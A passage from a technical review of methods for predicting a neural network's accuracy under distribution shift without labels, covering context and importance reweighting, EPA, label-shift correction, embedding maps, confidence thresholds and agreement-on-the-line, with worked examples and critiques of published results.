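A more general weakness is that the test set contained only 484 pedestrians in the road, compared with 11,169 outside it. Spread over 30 contexts, that is an average of about 16 per context, and a recall of 70 per cent measured on 16 people has a margin of error of about 22 points. Many of the contexts had few tests or none, and the researchers counted everyone in an untested context as missed, which made all the predictions for pedestrians in the road too low. O'Brien and colleagues present this as a sign that the method errs on the safe side. It did so here because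 of the rule for untested contexts, but if recall within a tested context differs between the domains, a prediction could just as easily be too high.

Obtaining the frequencies is another difficulty. The researchers counted them from annotated pedestrians in the new domain, as they had for the German cities. Weather records would not have been enough, because a company applying these 60 contexts to a new city would need to know, for example, what share of the city's pedestrians are in the road on dark residential streets.

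All four domains also came from the same collection of images as the test set. To see what happens with different cameras, the researchers applied the BDD results to JAAD, a set of driving videos from North America and Europe, and to Cityscapes, the images from German cities. For JAAD, they took 1,031 frames, one every three seconds, and marked by hand which pedestrians were in the road. They recorded the type of scene for just 100 frames and multiplied the scene frequencies by the brightness band frequencies, which is correct only if brightness and scene are independent.

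The predictions were now off by around 10 points, or 5 in the best case, which was pedestrians in the road in JAAD. The researchers had expected a consistent offset, because a new camera changes things that the three features leave out. A company could measure such an offset once and subtract it. But recall was higher than predicted in JAAD and lower than predicted in Cityscapes, so a correction learned from one dataset would have made the predictions for the other worse.

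One likely cause is the size of the pedestrians. Ponn, Kröger and Diermeyer had found that size mattered more than any other property of an object, but the nine features used here did not include it. The researchers left out pedestrians smaller than 300 pixels in all three collections. The JAAD and Cityscapes images have over twice as many pixels as the BDD images, so the same cut-off may include people who are farther away. Two collections are too few to confirm this cause, but they do show that errors of 2 or 3 points within one collection do not carry over to another.

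### Weighting single images instead of contexts

A company with unlabelled images from the new domain can reweight its test results without a list of contexts. It gives each test image x the weight

w(x) = p_O(x) / p_T(x),

which is how common such an image is in the operating domain divided by how common it is in the testing domain T. The average of w(x) × loss over the test images then estimates the loss in the new domain, because p_T(x) × w(x) = p_O(x). This is importance weighting, the estimator from the music-streaming example. The formula with contexts is a special case in which all images in a context have the same weight. In the day and night example, each day image has a weight of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and each night image a weight of 0.6/0.1, or 6.

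Nobody knows these probabilities for real images, so the ratio has to be estimated from the data. A common method is to train a second classifier to predict which of the two collections an image came from. If it gives an image a 75 per cent probability of being from the new domain, the odds are three to one and, if the collections are equally large, the weight is 3. This method doesn't use the labels, so it assumes covariate shift, which is why it failed after the fault in the data pipeline.

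Large differences between weights also make the estimate less precise. A standard formula for the effective number of cases, (Σw)² / Σw², gives about 265 for the 1,000 day and night images, so the weighted result is about as precise as one from 265 images drawn from the new domain. The problem is much worse with real images, because a good classifier can often recognize the camera or the city and tell the collections apart almost without error. Then nearly all the test images have weights close to zero, and the estimate depends on the few that look like the new ones.

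*Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) shows how an irrelevant property can ruin the estimate. If every test image has a date stamp in the left corner and every image from the new domain has one in the right corner, no test image could have come from the new domain. Every correct weight is then zero, and so is the estimated loss, even though the stamp has no effect on the network. Weights computed without the stamp might have worked well.

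Their remedy is to compute the weights only from properties that someone considers relevant. The user writes short yes-or-no rules, called slicing functions. For a network that judges whether a review is positive, one rule might check whether the text contains the word "not". The program runs the rules on both collections and weights the test data so that its pattern of answers matches that of the new data. Nobody has to count contexts by hand either, if the rules work on unlabelled data. A rule such as "the pedestrian is in the road" would not work, because someone or something would first have to find the pedestrian.

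Simple rules are sometimes wrong, since a review can contain "not" without being negative. Chen and colleagues therefore let users state how reliable each rule is and which rules are related, and the program uses this information to adjust the weights. When the rules captured the whole shift without mistakes, Mandoline's errors were up to three times smaller than those of ordinary importance weighting. When the rules were unreliable and missed part of a large shift, its errors were still up to two times smaller. In one sentiment analysis trial, Mandoline closely estimated a 23-point fall in accuracy.

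Mandoline and the context subspace date from the same year and have opposite strengths. O'Brien and colleagues used an algorithm to find features that affect the network's failures, whether or not those features would change in the new domain, while Mandoline's users pick the properties they expect to change. A property biases a prediction only if it both affects failures and changes in the new domain. If neither the algorithm nor the user picks such a property, the prediction will be wrong, and the error may not be detectable from the unlabelled data.

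### Keeping the weights as even as possible

A more recent method avoids estimating the ratio p_O(x)/p_T(x) at all. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, a paper from J.P. Morgan's AI research group, choose some summary figures, compute them for the unlabelled sample, and look for weights that give the old test data the same figures. Many sets of weights usually do so. The method, known as EPA, picks the set closest to equal weights, which limits the influence of any single case. The weight of case i is

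λ_i = exp(ξ · Φ(x_i)) / Σ_j exp(ξ · Φ(x_j)),

where Φ(x_i) is the list of values that enter the summary figures for that case, and ξ holds one adjustable number for each. A computer can find the right ξ quickly because the problem has a single best solution. The predicted loss is then Σ λ_i × loss_i. If the only summary figure is the share of night images, the result is the same 80 per cent as before.

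Averages alone are a poor summary of the data. A feature that is −1 in half the cases and +1 in the rest has the same average as one that is −2 in half and +2 in the rest, but a model that raises an alarm when the feature exceeds 1.5 would never raise it on the first dataset and would raise it half the time on the second. Amoukou and colleagues therefore divide each feature into ten bands and match the share of cases in every band. They do the same for the model's output. With 20 features and the output, this gives about 210 shares to match, whereas a table of all combinations of the 20 features would have 10²⁰ cells.

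Matching features one at a time can misestimate the failure rate because it ignores how often features occur together. Suppose that half the images in a new domain are taken at night, half are taken in rain, and a network fails on every image of a rainy night but on no others. If rain and darkness are independent, it fails on 25 per cent of images. If it rains every night and never by day, it fails on 50 per cent, though the separate shares of night and rain images are the same. Matching the distribution of outputs helps if the network gives unusual outputs on rainy nights, but not if it fails there with its usual confidence.

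Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on tables of data about people's incomes, credit and health. They created 292 shifts by splitting the data on one feature at a time, for instance at the median age, and keeping only a tenth of one side in the old data. In a second series, they also raised the share of positive labels from 20 per cent in the old data to 50 per cent in the new. For natural shifts, they applied a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 across American states and years.

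The comparison included the classifier method described above and two versions of SEES, a 2022 method that estimates a ratio for a few features and the label together. The model's error was the average gap between its predicted probability and the true label (0 or 1). The values below are the average absolute difference between the estimated and true errors for shifts that made the model worse.

| Shift | Rise in the model's error | EPA | SEES-C | SEES-D | Classifier weights |
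|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | up to 0.106 | 0.014 | 0.012 | 0.053 | 0.028 |
| One feature | 0.106 to 0.211 | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.044 | 0.026 |
| One feature and the labels | 0.272 to 0.336 | 0.064 | 0.222 | 0.235 | 0.249 |
| Other states and years | 0.240 to 0.338 | 0.055 | 0.186 | 0.163 | 0.167 |

For shifts in one feature, SEES-C is about as good as EPA but takes 448 seconds on average, compared with 4.6 for EPA. In the last two rows, EPA missed roughly a fifth of the rise in error, while the rival methods missed more than half. A plausible reason is that EPA matches the distribution of the model's outputs, which changes with the share of positive cases.

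A user may care less about the exact figure than about whether the network will perform worse in the new domain. For shifts in one feature, EPA detected 76.5 per cent of the harmful shifts and raised false alarms for 5.6 per cent of the harmless ones. SEES-D detected 79.1 per cent of the harmful shifts but raised false alarms for 17.8 per cent of the harmless ones.

These are some of the best results for reweighting, but the models were sets of decision trees, not neural networks. The data had a few meaningful columns, which avoided the problems of comparing raw images. In the artificial shifts, the old data always contained some cases like the new ones. Without such cases, no weights could have produced the right shares, just as no weighting of snowless images can produce a test set with 10 per cent snow. Amoukou and colleagues leave images and deep networks to future work.

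Matching summary figures also means that the new site doesn't have to share individual records. Hospitals often cannot share patient data for legal or commercial reasons, but they can publish the average age of their patients or the share who have diabetes. In *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, El-Hay and Yanover proposed weighting the patients in one data set until its statistics resemble those published for another, then calculating the model's performance with those weights. A published table rarely states how many patients are both old and diabetic, so the difficulty with rainy nights is greater here.

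### Correcting for a change in the labels

Under label shift, a test case's weight should be its label's frequency in the new domain divided by that label's frequency in the old one. Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, consider label shift a reasonable assumption where the label causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms. However, label frequencies in the new domain can't be counted directly because its data has no labels.

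The network's outputs can stand in for them. In the earlier melanoma example, the network flagged 80 per cent of melanomas and 5 per cent of harmless lesions at the clinic. If m is the unknown share of melanomas among the app's users, it should flag a share of their photos equal to

0.80 × m + 0.05 × (1 − m).

If the network flags 5.75 per cent of the lesions in the app, then m = (0.0575 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.01, so 1 per cent of the lesions are melanomas. Each melanoma case from the clinic then gets a weight of 0.01/0.10 = 0.1, and each harmless case gets a weight of 0.99/0.90 = 1.1. The weighted test results show that only 14 per cent of flagged lesions in the app are melanomas. With more than two classes, there is one such equation for each possible output, and a computer solves them together. Lee and colleagues extend the correction to labels that are continuous numbers, starting from a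 guess at the ratio and improving it in stages.

The calculation requires a lot of data when the class of interest is rare. With 1,000 photos from the app, the flagged share has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. The resulting margin for m is 1.9 points, nearly twice the true value of m. With 100,000 photos, the margin for m is about 0.2 points.

A larger sample does not help if the assumption is false. Phone photos are blurrier than clinical ones, and the network might flag 6 per cent of harmless lesions in them instead of 5. It would then flag 6.74 per cent of all photos, and the company would use the equation to calculate that 2.3 per cent of the lesions were melanomas, more than double the true share. It would conclude that 27 per cent of flagged lesions were melanomas, when the real figure was 12 per cent. The company would need confirmed diagnoses for some of the flagged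 lesions to discover the mistake.

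## Can a network's internal features show where it will fail?

Reweighting by context works only with properties that someone has thought of and recorded. A network's embeddings also describe each image, without annotation. In 2022, O'Brien and colleagues used embeddings in place of context features. They divided the embedding space into regions, measured how often the network failed in each region during testing, and counted how many images from the new domain fell into each. They call the result an embedding map.

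### Building the map

The method starts by running the labelled test images through the network, which turns each image into an embedding, for example a list of 4,096 numbers, and gives an output. In a two-class task, comparing the output with the label gives one of four outcomes. A melanoma classifier can detect a melanoma (true positive), miss one (false negative), flag a harmless lesion (false positive) or clear a harmless lesion (true negative).

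A program then fits a decision tree that guesses the outcome from the embedding. Each question in the tree asks whether one of the 4,096 numbers is above or below a threshold. The program picks the number and the threshold that tell it most about the outcome, splits the images accordingly, and repeats this within each part, to a depth of at most ten questions. The end points of the tree are its leaves. Each leaf covers one region of the embedding space, and at most ten of the 4,096 numbers define it. The rate of outcome a in leaf l is

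p(a | l) = (test images in leaf l with outcome a) / (all test images in leaf l).

A tree sends every embedding to some leaf, however strange the image. The researchers therefore use the test images in each leaf to set limits. For each number the tree used to reach the leaf, the limits are the smallest and largest values among those images. A new image counts as tested only if all its values for these numbers lie within the limits.

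Finally, the unlabelled images from the new domain go through the network and down the tree. If M_l of the M images land inside the border of leaf l, the predicted share of outcome a is

p(a) = Σ (M_l / M) × p(a | l).

Images outside the borders make up the unknown outcome. The formula is the same as for contexts, except that an algorithm has defined the contexts.

Suppose a tree has only one question, which is whether the seventh number in the embedding exceeds 2. Of 1,000 test images, 800 fall below the threshold, and the network fails on 40 of them, or 5 per cent. It fails on 80 of the other 200, or 40 per cent, and their values run from 2.1 to 6. Of 1,000 images from the new domain, 500 land inside the first border and 400 inside the second, while 100 have values above 6. The predicted failure rate is

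0.5 × 5 + 0.4 × 40 = 18.5 per cent,

compared with 12 per cent in the test. A further 10 per cent of the images have an unknown outcome, so the true rate should lie between 18.5 and 28.5 per cent, provided that the network fails as often within each leaf as it did before.

A network's internal features may not show where it will fail. The last layer computes the output from the embedding alone, so two images with the same embedding get the same output. If a pedestrian in fog produces the same embedding as an empty pavement, the network will miss the pedestrian with high confidence, and the map will put the image in a leaf where nearly all the test outputs were right. No method that uses only the embedding can detect such a failure.

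### Boxes around the tested images

O'Brien and colleagues describe their borders as convex hulls, but their formula gives boxes with sides parallel to the axes. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. If the test images in a leaf lie along a line from (0, 0) to (10, 10), the hull is that line, but the box is the whole square, including the corner at (0, 10), which is far from any test image. A box is easy to compute, but more images count as tested with a box than with a hull. The box also leaves out every number that the tree did not use, so an image can differ from all the test images in thousands of ways and still count as tested.

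In small leaves, boxes have the opposite fault, because they exclude many images even when the domain hasn't changed. If a leaf holds N test images, the chance that another image from the same source falls outside their range on a given number is 2/(N + 1). With 20 test images and ten unrelated numbers, the new image has a 63 per cent chance of landing outside the box. With 1,000 test images, the chance is about 2 per cent. A company should therefore first measure the unknown share on fresh images from its old domain, and treat only an increase above that level as a sign of change.

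*Outside the Box* (2019) had already put boxes like these around the values in a network's layers for a different purpose, to detect novel inputs. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) notes that such boxes are imprecise. *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (2022) formally defines one remedy, which is to use several boxes and extend their sides slightly beyond the outermost examples. The leaves of an embedding map already provide several boxes, but O'Brien and colleagues did not extend them beyond the examples.

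### Trials on pedestrians, skin lesions and animals

The researchers tried the map on three tasks with two classes each. For pedestrians, they tested networks on image patches from BDD and predicted their performance on patches from Cityscapes and JAAD. For melanoma, they tested networks on skin images from HAM10000 and predicted their performance on images from SIIM-ISIC. The third task was telling animals from objects. There they tested networks on STL10, which has only daytime images, and predicted their performance on CODaN, which includes night images, and CIFAR-10, whose images have a third of the resolution of STL10's. They adapted three existing network designs, VGG, AlexNet and DenseNet, for each task, which gave 15 predictions across the five new collections.

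The pedestrian task was easier than real deployment. The researchers cut out the pedestrians using hand-drawn boxes, so producing even the "unlabelled" images from Germany required labels. A car driving through Munich would record whole street scenes. The researchers also resized the pedestrian patches, some of them tiny, to 100 by 100 pixels, while the patches without pedestrians had that size from the start. A network could have used the resulting blur as a shortcut for detecting pedestrians, and this would have worked equally well in all three collections. In the animal task, the researchers left out every class that the networks had not seen in training.

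For DenseNet on JAAD, the map predicted a failure rate of 10 per cent, with another 11 per cent of the images unknown. The true failure rate was 12 per cent, within the resulting range of 10 to 21 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues report that the true rate fell within such a range for every task and design except VGG on animals, where it was slightly too high. Their scores suggest that AlexNet on CODaN was another exception. The predicted failure rate implied by the scores was about 2 per cent and the unknown share was 15 per cent, so the range ended at about 17 per cent, but the true rate was 20 per cent.

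### Was it the best method in 13 of 15 cases?

O'Brien and colleagues claim the best predictions so far in 13 of the 15 cases. Their measure is an F1 score that compares the predicted share of correct outputs, p, with the true share, q. They do not print the formula, but

F1 = 2 × min(p, q) / (p + q)

reproduces their scores for DenseNet on JAAD. A perfect prediction scores 1. Because the unknown images could be right or wrong, they calculated one score with all of them counted as correct and another with all of them counted as failures. The rival was their own context subspace from 2021, which needs recorded properties such as weather or the patient's age. The failure rates below follow from other scores in the paper.

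| New images and network | True failure rate (%) | F1, context subspace | F1, map, unknowns correct | F1, map, unknowns failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, VGG | 7 | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.972 |
| Cityscapes, AlexNet | 11 | 0.964 | 0.984 | 0.954 |
| Cityscapes, DenseNet | 24 | 0.956 | 0.947 | 0.945 |
| JAAD, VGG | 6 | 0.958 | 0.988 | 0.959 |
| JAAD, AlexNet | 10 | 0.927 | 0.986 | 0.927 |
| JAAD, DenseNet | 12 | 0.954 | 0.987 | 0.948 |
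| SIIM-ISIC, VGG | 21 | 0.908 | 0.935 | 0.935 |
| SIIM-ISIC, AlexNet | 22 | 0.923 | 0.970 | 0.940 |
| SIIM-ISIC, DenseNet | 41 | 0.971 | 0.800 | 0.929 |

The table has only nine cases because the animal collections had no recorded context features, so the rival method could not run on them. Six of the map's 13 wins were therefore uncontested. In the nine cases where both methods ran, the map won seven if the unknown images counted as correct, one of them by 0.985 to 0.984. If those images counted as failures, the map won three, tied one and lost five.

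Without labels, a company cannot tell in advance which way of counting the unknown images will give the higher score, so it can only report the range. Counting them as correct gave the higher score in all six pedestrian cases, while counting them as failures did so in all six animal cases.

The F1 scores also make the predictions look more accurate than they are. If a network is right on 90 per cent of images, predicting that it will never fail gives an F1 score of 0.947. Predicting an accuracy of 82 per cent or 99 per cent gives a score of about 0.95 in both cases, although the true failure rate is 10 per cent and these predictions imply rates of 18 and 1 per cent.

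Errors are easier to judge in percentage points. With unknown images counted as correct, the map's predictions for pedestrians were within about 3 points of the true rate in five of the six cases and off by about 8 in the other. This is encouraging, given that predictions for the pedestrian detector in the 2021 study were off by around 10 points on the same two collections, though finding pedestrians in whole scenes is a harder task. For melanoma, the errors were about 10 points for VGG, 5 for AlexNet and 29 for DenseNet. The map still scored 0.80 for DenseNet, even though it predicted failures on 12 per cent of images and the network failed on 41 per cent. The context subspace was off by less than 4 points for the same network.

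In the animal cases, almost all of the warning came from the unknown share. The predicted failure rates for the tested regions, inferred from the scores, were 2 per cent or less, while the true rates ranged from 8 to 20 per cent. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the predicted 2 per cent of failures and the 13 per cent unknown added up to the true failure rate of 15 per cent, which gave a perfect score of 1.000. But that sum counts every unknown image as a failure, when guessing would have got half of them right. The network probably got some of them right and failed more often in the tested regions than predicted, and the two errors cancelled out.

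The melanoma F1 scores cover all failures together, so they cannot show whether the map's separate rate for missed melanomas is accurate, which is what a patient would most want to know. According to O'Brien's thesis, only 584 of the 33,126 images in SIIM-ISIC show melanomas. Missed melanomas can therefore account for less than 2 percentage points of the failure rates in the table, and nearly all the other failures must be false alarms.

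### Using the map to reject single outputs

Discarding every output from a leaf where most test images had failed, while keeping outputs with an unknown outcome, helped in only five of the 15 cases. O'Brien and colleagues write that it helped in three of the five cases with a failure rate of at least 15 per cent, and the thesis repeats this count. But their table lists six such cases and shows an improvement in four: all three melanoma networks, and DenseNet on Cityscapes. The largest gain was for DenseNet on melanoma, where the F1 score rose from 0.741 with every output kept to 0.822. In all 15 cases, discarding the same number of outputs with the lowest confidence instead gave a worse score than keeping every output.

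The two cases without an improvement were AlexNet on CODaN and on CIFAR-10. Most of the failures in those cases came from images outside the boxes, all of which the rule kept. The researchers conclude that the rule works less well for very large shifts. A company could also discard the unknown images, but it would lose many correct outputs in a domain like JAAD.

They mention other limits too. A hull may be the wrong shape for the tested region, and distance to the nearest test images might work better than a sharp border. An adversarial image, which someone has altered slightly to fool the network, could stay inside a box because it keeps most features of the original. They chose the depth of ten arbitrarily. They did little testing of other depths because the results were good and the trees stopped growing before reaching the maximum number of leaves. The predictions also have no margin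 of error, so a leaf with three failures in five test images gets the same 60 per cent failure rate as one with 300 in 500.

### Better ways to find regions of failure

Researchers in another field, called error slice discovery, look for groups of similar inputs on which a model does badly. They need labelled data to find these groups, and they mostly want to help developers repair the model. But the groups could also replace the leaves of an embedding map.

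In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) argue that straight-line distance is a poor measure of how alike two embeddings are, because the embeddings of real images tend to lie on a curved surface. Their method, MCSD, links each image to its nearest neighbours, then searches for a set of images with high loss and many links between them. It can therefore follow a curved region that a box would cover badly. The embeddings come from a separate, general-purpose image model, not from the network under test.

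They compared MCSD with three earlier methods on a benchmark whose creators had marked the weak groups. Of the ten images that MCSD ranked highest, 47 to 61 per cent belonged to the marked group, depending on the type of weakness. Domino, the best earlier method, reached 36 to 53 per cent. MCSD was clearly better, but about half of its top-ranked images were still outside the marked group, and the data did not come from a new domain.

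Object detectors need a different kind of embedding, because one image can contain both successes and failures. *VISLIX* (2025) makes an embedding for each detection that includes its surroundings. In one example, a wider view shows that some barrels are in a motorcycle's sidecar, which probably caused the detector's error. *VISLIX* then groups the false alarms and missed objects, and adds nearby correct detections to calculate each group's precision and recall. O'Brien and colleagues expected their map to work for detection too but did not test this.

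A safety engineer also needs to know what a region means. A context such as "dark residential street" suggests which images to collect next, unlike "number 1,307 is above 0.4". *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) similarly calls rules based on neuron values opaque and uninformative from a system safety perspective.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a type of network that first estimates named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then computes its output from them. The method changes one concept at a time to measure how much the output moves, keeps the concepts that matter most for the errors, and groups the errors by their values on these concepts. The explanation of a group therefore comes from the network's own calculation, whereas earlier methods often used a separate language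 model to describe the group. But the developer has to build the network this way and obtain the concepts to train it with. In *HiBug2* (2025), a large model first tags the images, and a program then looks for groups among the tags. If the tags are accurate enough, they could supply the context features that O'Brien and colleagues had to take from existing annotations.

### Do signs of failure carry over to a new domain?

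An embedding map is useful only if the features that accompany failure in testing also accompany it elsewhere. Recent studies of individual errors give the best evidence on this. Most report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

Internal features predict failures well on familiar kinds of data. *FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) studied networks that match images with written descriptions. It converted the networks' internal values into 49,152 features, most of them zero for any one image, and trained a small network to predict failures from the 300 strongest. The AUROC was 0.94 on CIFAR-10, 0.86 on CIFAR-100 and 0.81 on ImageNet. Of the variants compared, the one that skipped this conversion did worst, so the raw embedding may not be the best basis for a map. The test images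 had the same kinds of damage as the training images, such as blur, so the study did not test the method on a new kind of shift.

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) tests this on a model that controls a robot from camera images and instructions. The researchers fitted a monitor to the model's internal values while something blocked part of the camera's view. In failed attempts under those conditions, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.972. When the camera shook instead, its AUROC fell to 0.689. A simpler monitor's AUROC fell only from 0.654 to 0.635, but it was weak in both conditions.

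Such a drop may happen when an internal feature stops tracking the property it seemed to represent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examined a feature in a language model that responded to mentions of living rooms. On the same scale, the feature scored 0.99 at identifying these mentions in familiar text but only 0.64 in shifted text. A decision tree that relies on a few individual numbers from an embedding runs the same risk.

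Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, give limits for how often their robot monitor misses failures and raises false alarms. On tasks the monitor had not seen before, the limits held in up to 86 per cent of runs, compared with at most 21 per cent for other methods.

Embeddings can also change a great deal for reasons unrelated to the task. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) plotted the embeddings of tissue patches and found that they often grouped more clearly by hospital than by type of cancer. For one model, a patch's position in the plot could identify its hospital almost without error. Patches from a new hospital might then form their own group. If the tree uses the numbers that differ between hospitals, nearly all the patches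 will count as unknown, and the predicted range will be too wide to use. If it uses other numbers, the patches will count as tested, and the map will not show that the hospital is new.

Some researchers predict performance without collecting images from the new domain. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) measure the shape of the cloud that each class forms among the embeddings of familiar images. Networks whose clouds had fewer effective dimensions tended to do worse on other data sets, and this measure predicted performance there better than held-out accuracy did. In 20 network designs with two published versions each, the version with lower held-out accuracy sometimes did better on the other data sets, and the shape of the clouds indicated when. However, those data sets had new classes, so the researchers had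 to train a new last layer for each. The measure can therefore help someone choose a network to adapt, but it does not estimate how often a fixed network will fail in a particular domain.

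## Can confidence and agreement stand in for labels?

An embedding map uses the numbers that enter a network's last layer, but many other methods use only what comes out of it. A classifier gives every class a probability and outputs the class with the highest one. That highest probability is the network's confidence. A company with an unlabelled target sample can collect these probabilities just by running the network, without recording context features or building a map. Their weakness is that they come from the same network whose reliability is in doubt.

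### Average confidence

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70 per cent of the outputs with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. Arnold and colleagues noted that a calibrated network's average confidence over a target sample equals its accuracy on that sample.

Most modern networks are overconfident, so their average confidence is usually higher than their accuracy. The standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw scores, one for each class, by a single number before computing probabilities from them. A number above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme without changing the predicted class. Developers choose the number that makes confidence match accuracy as closely as possible on held-out data, but a network calibrated on that data can still be overconfident in a new domain.

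In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) measured how far average confidence was from actual accuracy for a standard network design. On a shift in satellite images, the difference was 33.5 percentage points before temperature scaling and 12.8 after it. On natural shifts of ImageNet, such as a newly collected test set, it was 18.1 points before and 6.0 after.

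### Subtracting the overconfidence

Developers can measure a network's overconfidence in the old domain, where they have labels. If it is the same in the new domain, they can subtract it. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, call this the difference of confidences:

predicted accuracy = held-out accuracy − (average confidence on held-out data − average confidence on the target sample).

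Suppose a network has an accuracy of 80 per cent and an average confidence of 88 per cent on held-out data. On the target sample, its average confidence falls to 75 per cent. Average confidence alone predicts an accuracy of 75 per cent, while the difference of confidences subtracts the 13-point drop from the held-out accuracy and predicts 67 per cent. If the true accuracy is 55 per cent, the network's overconfidence has grown from 8 points to 20, and the second prediction is still 12 points too high. The method typically fails in this way because networks tend to become more overconfident as the data become less familiar.

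Guillory and colleagues therefore also tried a version that learns how far accuracy falls for a given fall in confidence. They fitted a straight line relating the two on labelled ImageNet images that had been artificially damaged, for instance with noise or blur, then used it to predict accuracy on natural shifts such as video frames and artistic renditions. Assuming that accuracy stayed at its held-out level would have given an average error of 23 percentage points on the natural shifts. They report that predictions from the fitted line had about 46 per cent less error than those of other methods on the difficult natural shifts.

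### Counting confident outputs

One can also estimate accuracy as the share of predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold, rather than as the average confidence. Deng and Zheng's results show that a fixed threshold that suits one task can be far off for another. With a threshold of 0.7, the typical (root mean square) error was 1.5 points for three collections of everyday photographs but 18 points for two collections of digits. With a threshold of 0.9, the error for the photographs rose to 7 points.

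Garg and colleagues use held-out data to set the threshold, a method called average thresholded confidence. If the network is right on 80 per cent of the held-out images, the developer sets the threshold at the confidence that 80 per cent of all the held-out images exceed. If 63 per cent of the images in the target sample exceed the same threshold, the predicted accuracy is 63 per cent. Overconfidence alone does not harm the prediction, because raising all confidences by the same rule would raise the threshold too.

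Some outputs above the threshold are wrong and some below it are right. The prediction is exact if these two groups are equally large. The threshold is chosen to make them equal on the held-out data, but they may differ in a new domain. If 630 of 1,000 target images score above the threshold, the predicted accuracy is 63 per cent. This is correct if 50 outputs above the threshold are wrong and 50 below it are right. If the new domain produces more confident mistakes, there might be 130 wrong outputs above the threshold and 40 right ones below. The true accuracy is then 630 − 130 + 40 = 540 out of 1,000, or 54 per cent, and the prediction is 9 points too high.

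The method provably predicts accuracy correctly in a simple artificial case where a classifier uses one reliable feature and one shortcut, and only the strength of the shortcut changes between domains. This holds however weak the shortcut becomes. But the prediction can be too high if the reliable feature also covers a narrower range in the new domain.

They also tested the method on a wide range of data. The values below are average errors in percentage points after temperature scaling. For these results, they applied the threshold to entropy, which measures how widely an output spreads its probability over the classes. Entropy usually worked slightly better than confidence.

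| New data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial damage | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Product reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 17 classes of living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| 17 classes of living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
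| 26 classes of objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

Thresholded confidence was the most accurate of the three in every row, and its errors in the upper rows are small enough to be useful. The last two rows are for networks tested on new varieties of a familiar class, as if a network had learned "dog" from some breeds and was then tested on others. A new country may well contain such varieties, for example vehicles not sold in the original one. The errors in these two rows, 11 and 18 points, could easily reverse a decision not to launch.

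Fitting a line to labelled data helped only partly in this situation. Garg and colleagues fitted one for the difference of confidences on living things of familiar subtypes, then applied it to new subtypes. The error fell from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but thresholded confidence was off by only 10.2 points without any fitted line. (They also proved that no label-free method can work for every shift.)

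### Disagreement between two networks

If a developer trains the same network design twice on the same data, with different random choices, the two networks will give different outputs for some inputs. The developer can estimate the error rate as the share of the target sample on which the two networks disagree.

A small calculation shows why these two rates might be equal. Take a group of skin images for which 80 per cent of all possible training runs would produce a network that answers "melanoma", while the other 20 per cent would answer "benign". Suppose that 80 per cent of the lesions in this group really are melanomas. A network from a random run is then right with a probability of

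0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent,

because it can be right about a melanoma or about a benign lesion. Two networks from random runs agree with exactly the same probability, because both can answer "melanoma" or both can answer "benign". With more classes, both probabilities are the sum of the squared shares of the runs. The assumption is a form of calibration, in which the share of training runs that choose a class must match how often that class is correct.

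This assumption fails when the networks make the same mistakes. If both have learned that an animal on grass is a cow, both will call a camel on grass a cow, and the method will count that answer as correct. In tests by Garg and colleagues, estimates from disagreement were off by 6.2 points on natural shifts of ImageNet, about the same as average confidence. They were off by 23.5 points for new subtypes of living things and by 17.9 for product reviews, where average confidence was off by 2.4. The method also doubles the computation needed for training.

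### Agreement on the line

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) builds on the accuracy lines of Miller and colleagues, which need labels from the new domain. Baek and colleagues instead plotted how often pairs of networks agreed on held-out data against how often they agreed on new data, which requires no labels. These points also fell on a line. For neural networks, it had nearly the same slope and offset as the accuracy line, so it can stand in for that line even when agreement does not equal accuracy.

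The simplest version of their method has four steps:

1. Run several networks on the held-out data and on the target sample, and calculate how often each pair agrees on each.
2. Apply the probit transformation Φ⁻¹ to all these agreement rates.
3. Fit a straight line through the points, one for each pair, to get a slope and an offset.
4. Use this slope and offset in the earlier formula for the accuracy line to turn the network's held-out accuracy into a prediction.

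In the earlier hospital example, a network with a held-out accuracy of 95 per cent could reach 87.5 per cent or only 74, depending on the slope. Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 96 per cent of the old images and 89 per cent of the new ones, while a second pair agrees on 90 and 81.5 per cent. These two points give a slope of 0.7 and an offset of about zero. The predicted accuracy is therefore 87.5 per cent, which meets the hospital's requirement of 85.

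A refined version also uses the agreement rates of the network in question. If accuracy and agreement follow the same line, subtracting one from the other removes the offset. Writing z for the probit transformation, each pair of networks A and B gives the equation

½ [z(new accuracy of A) + z(new accuracy of B)] = z(new agreement) + slope × { ½ [z(old accuracy of A) + z(old accuracy of B)] − z(old agreement) }.

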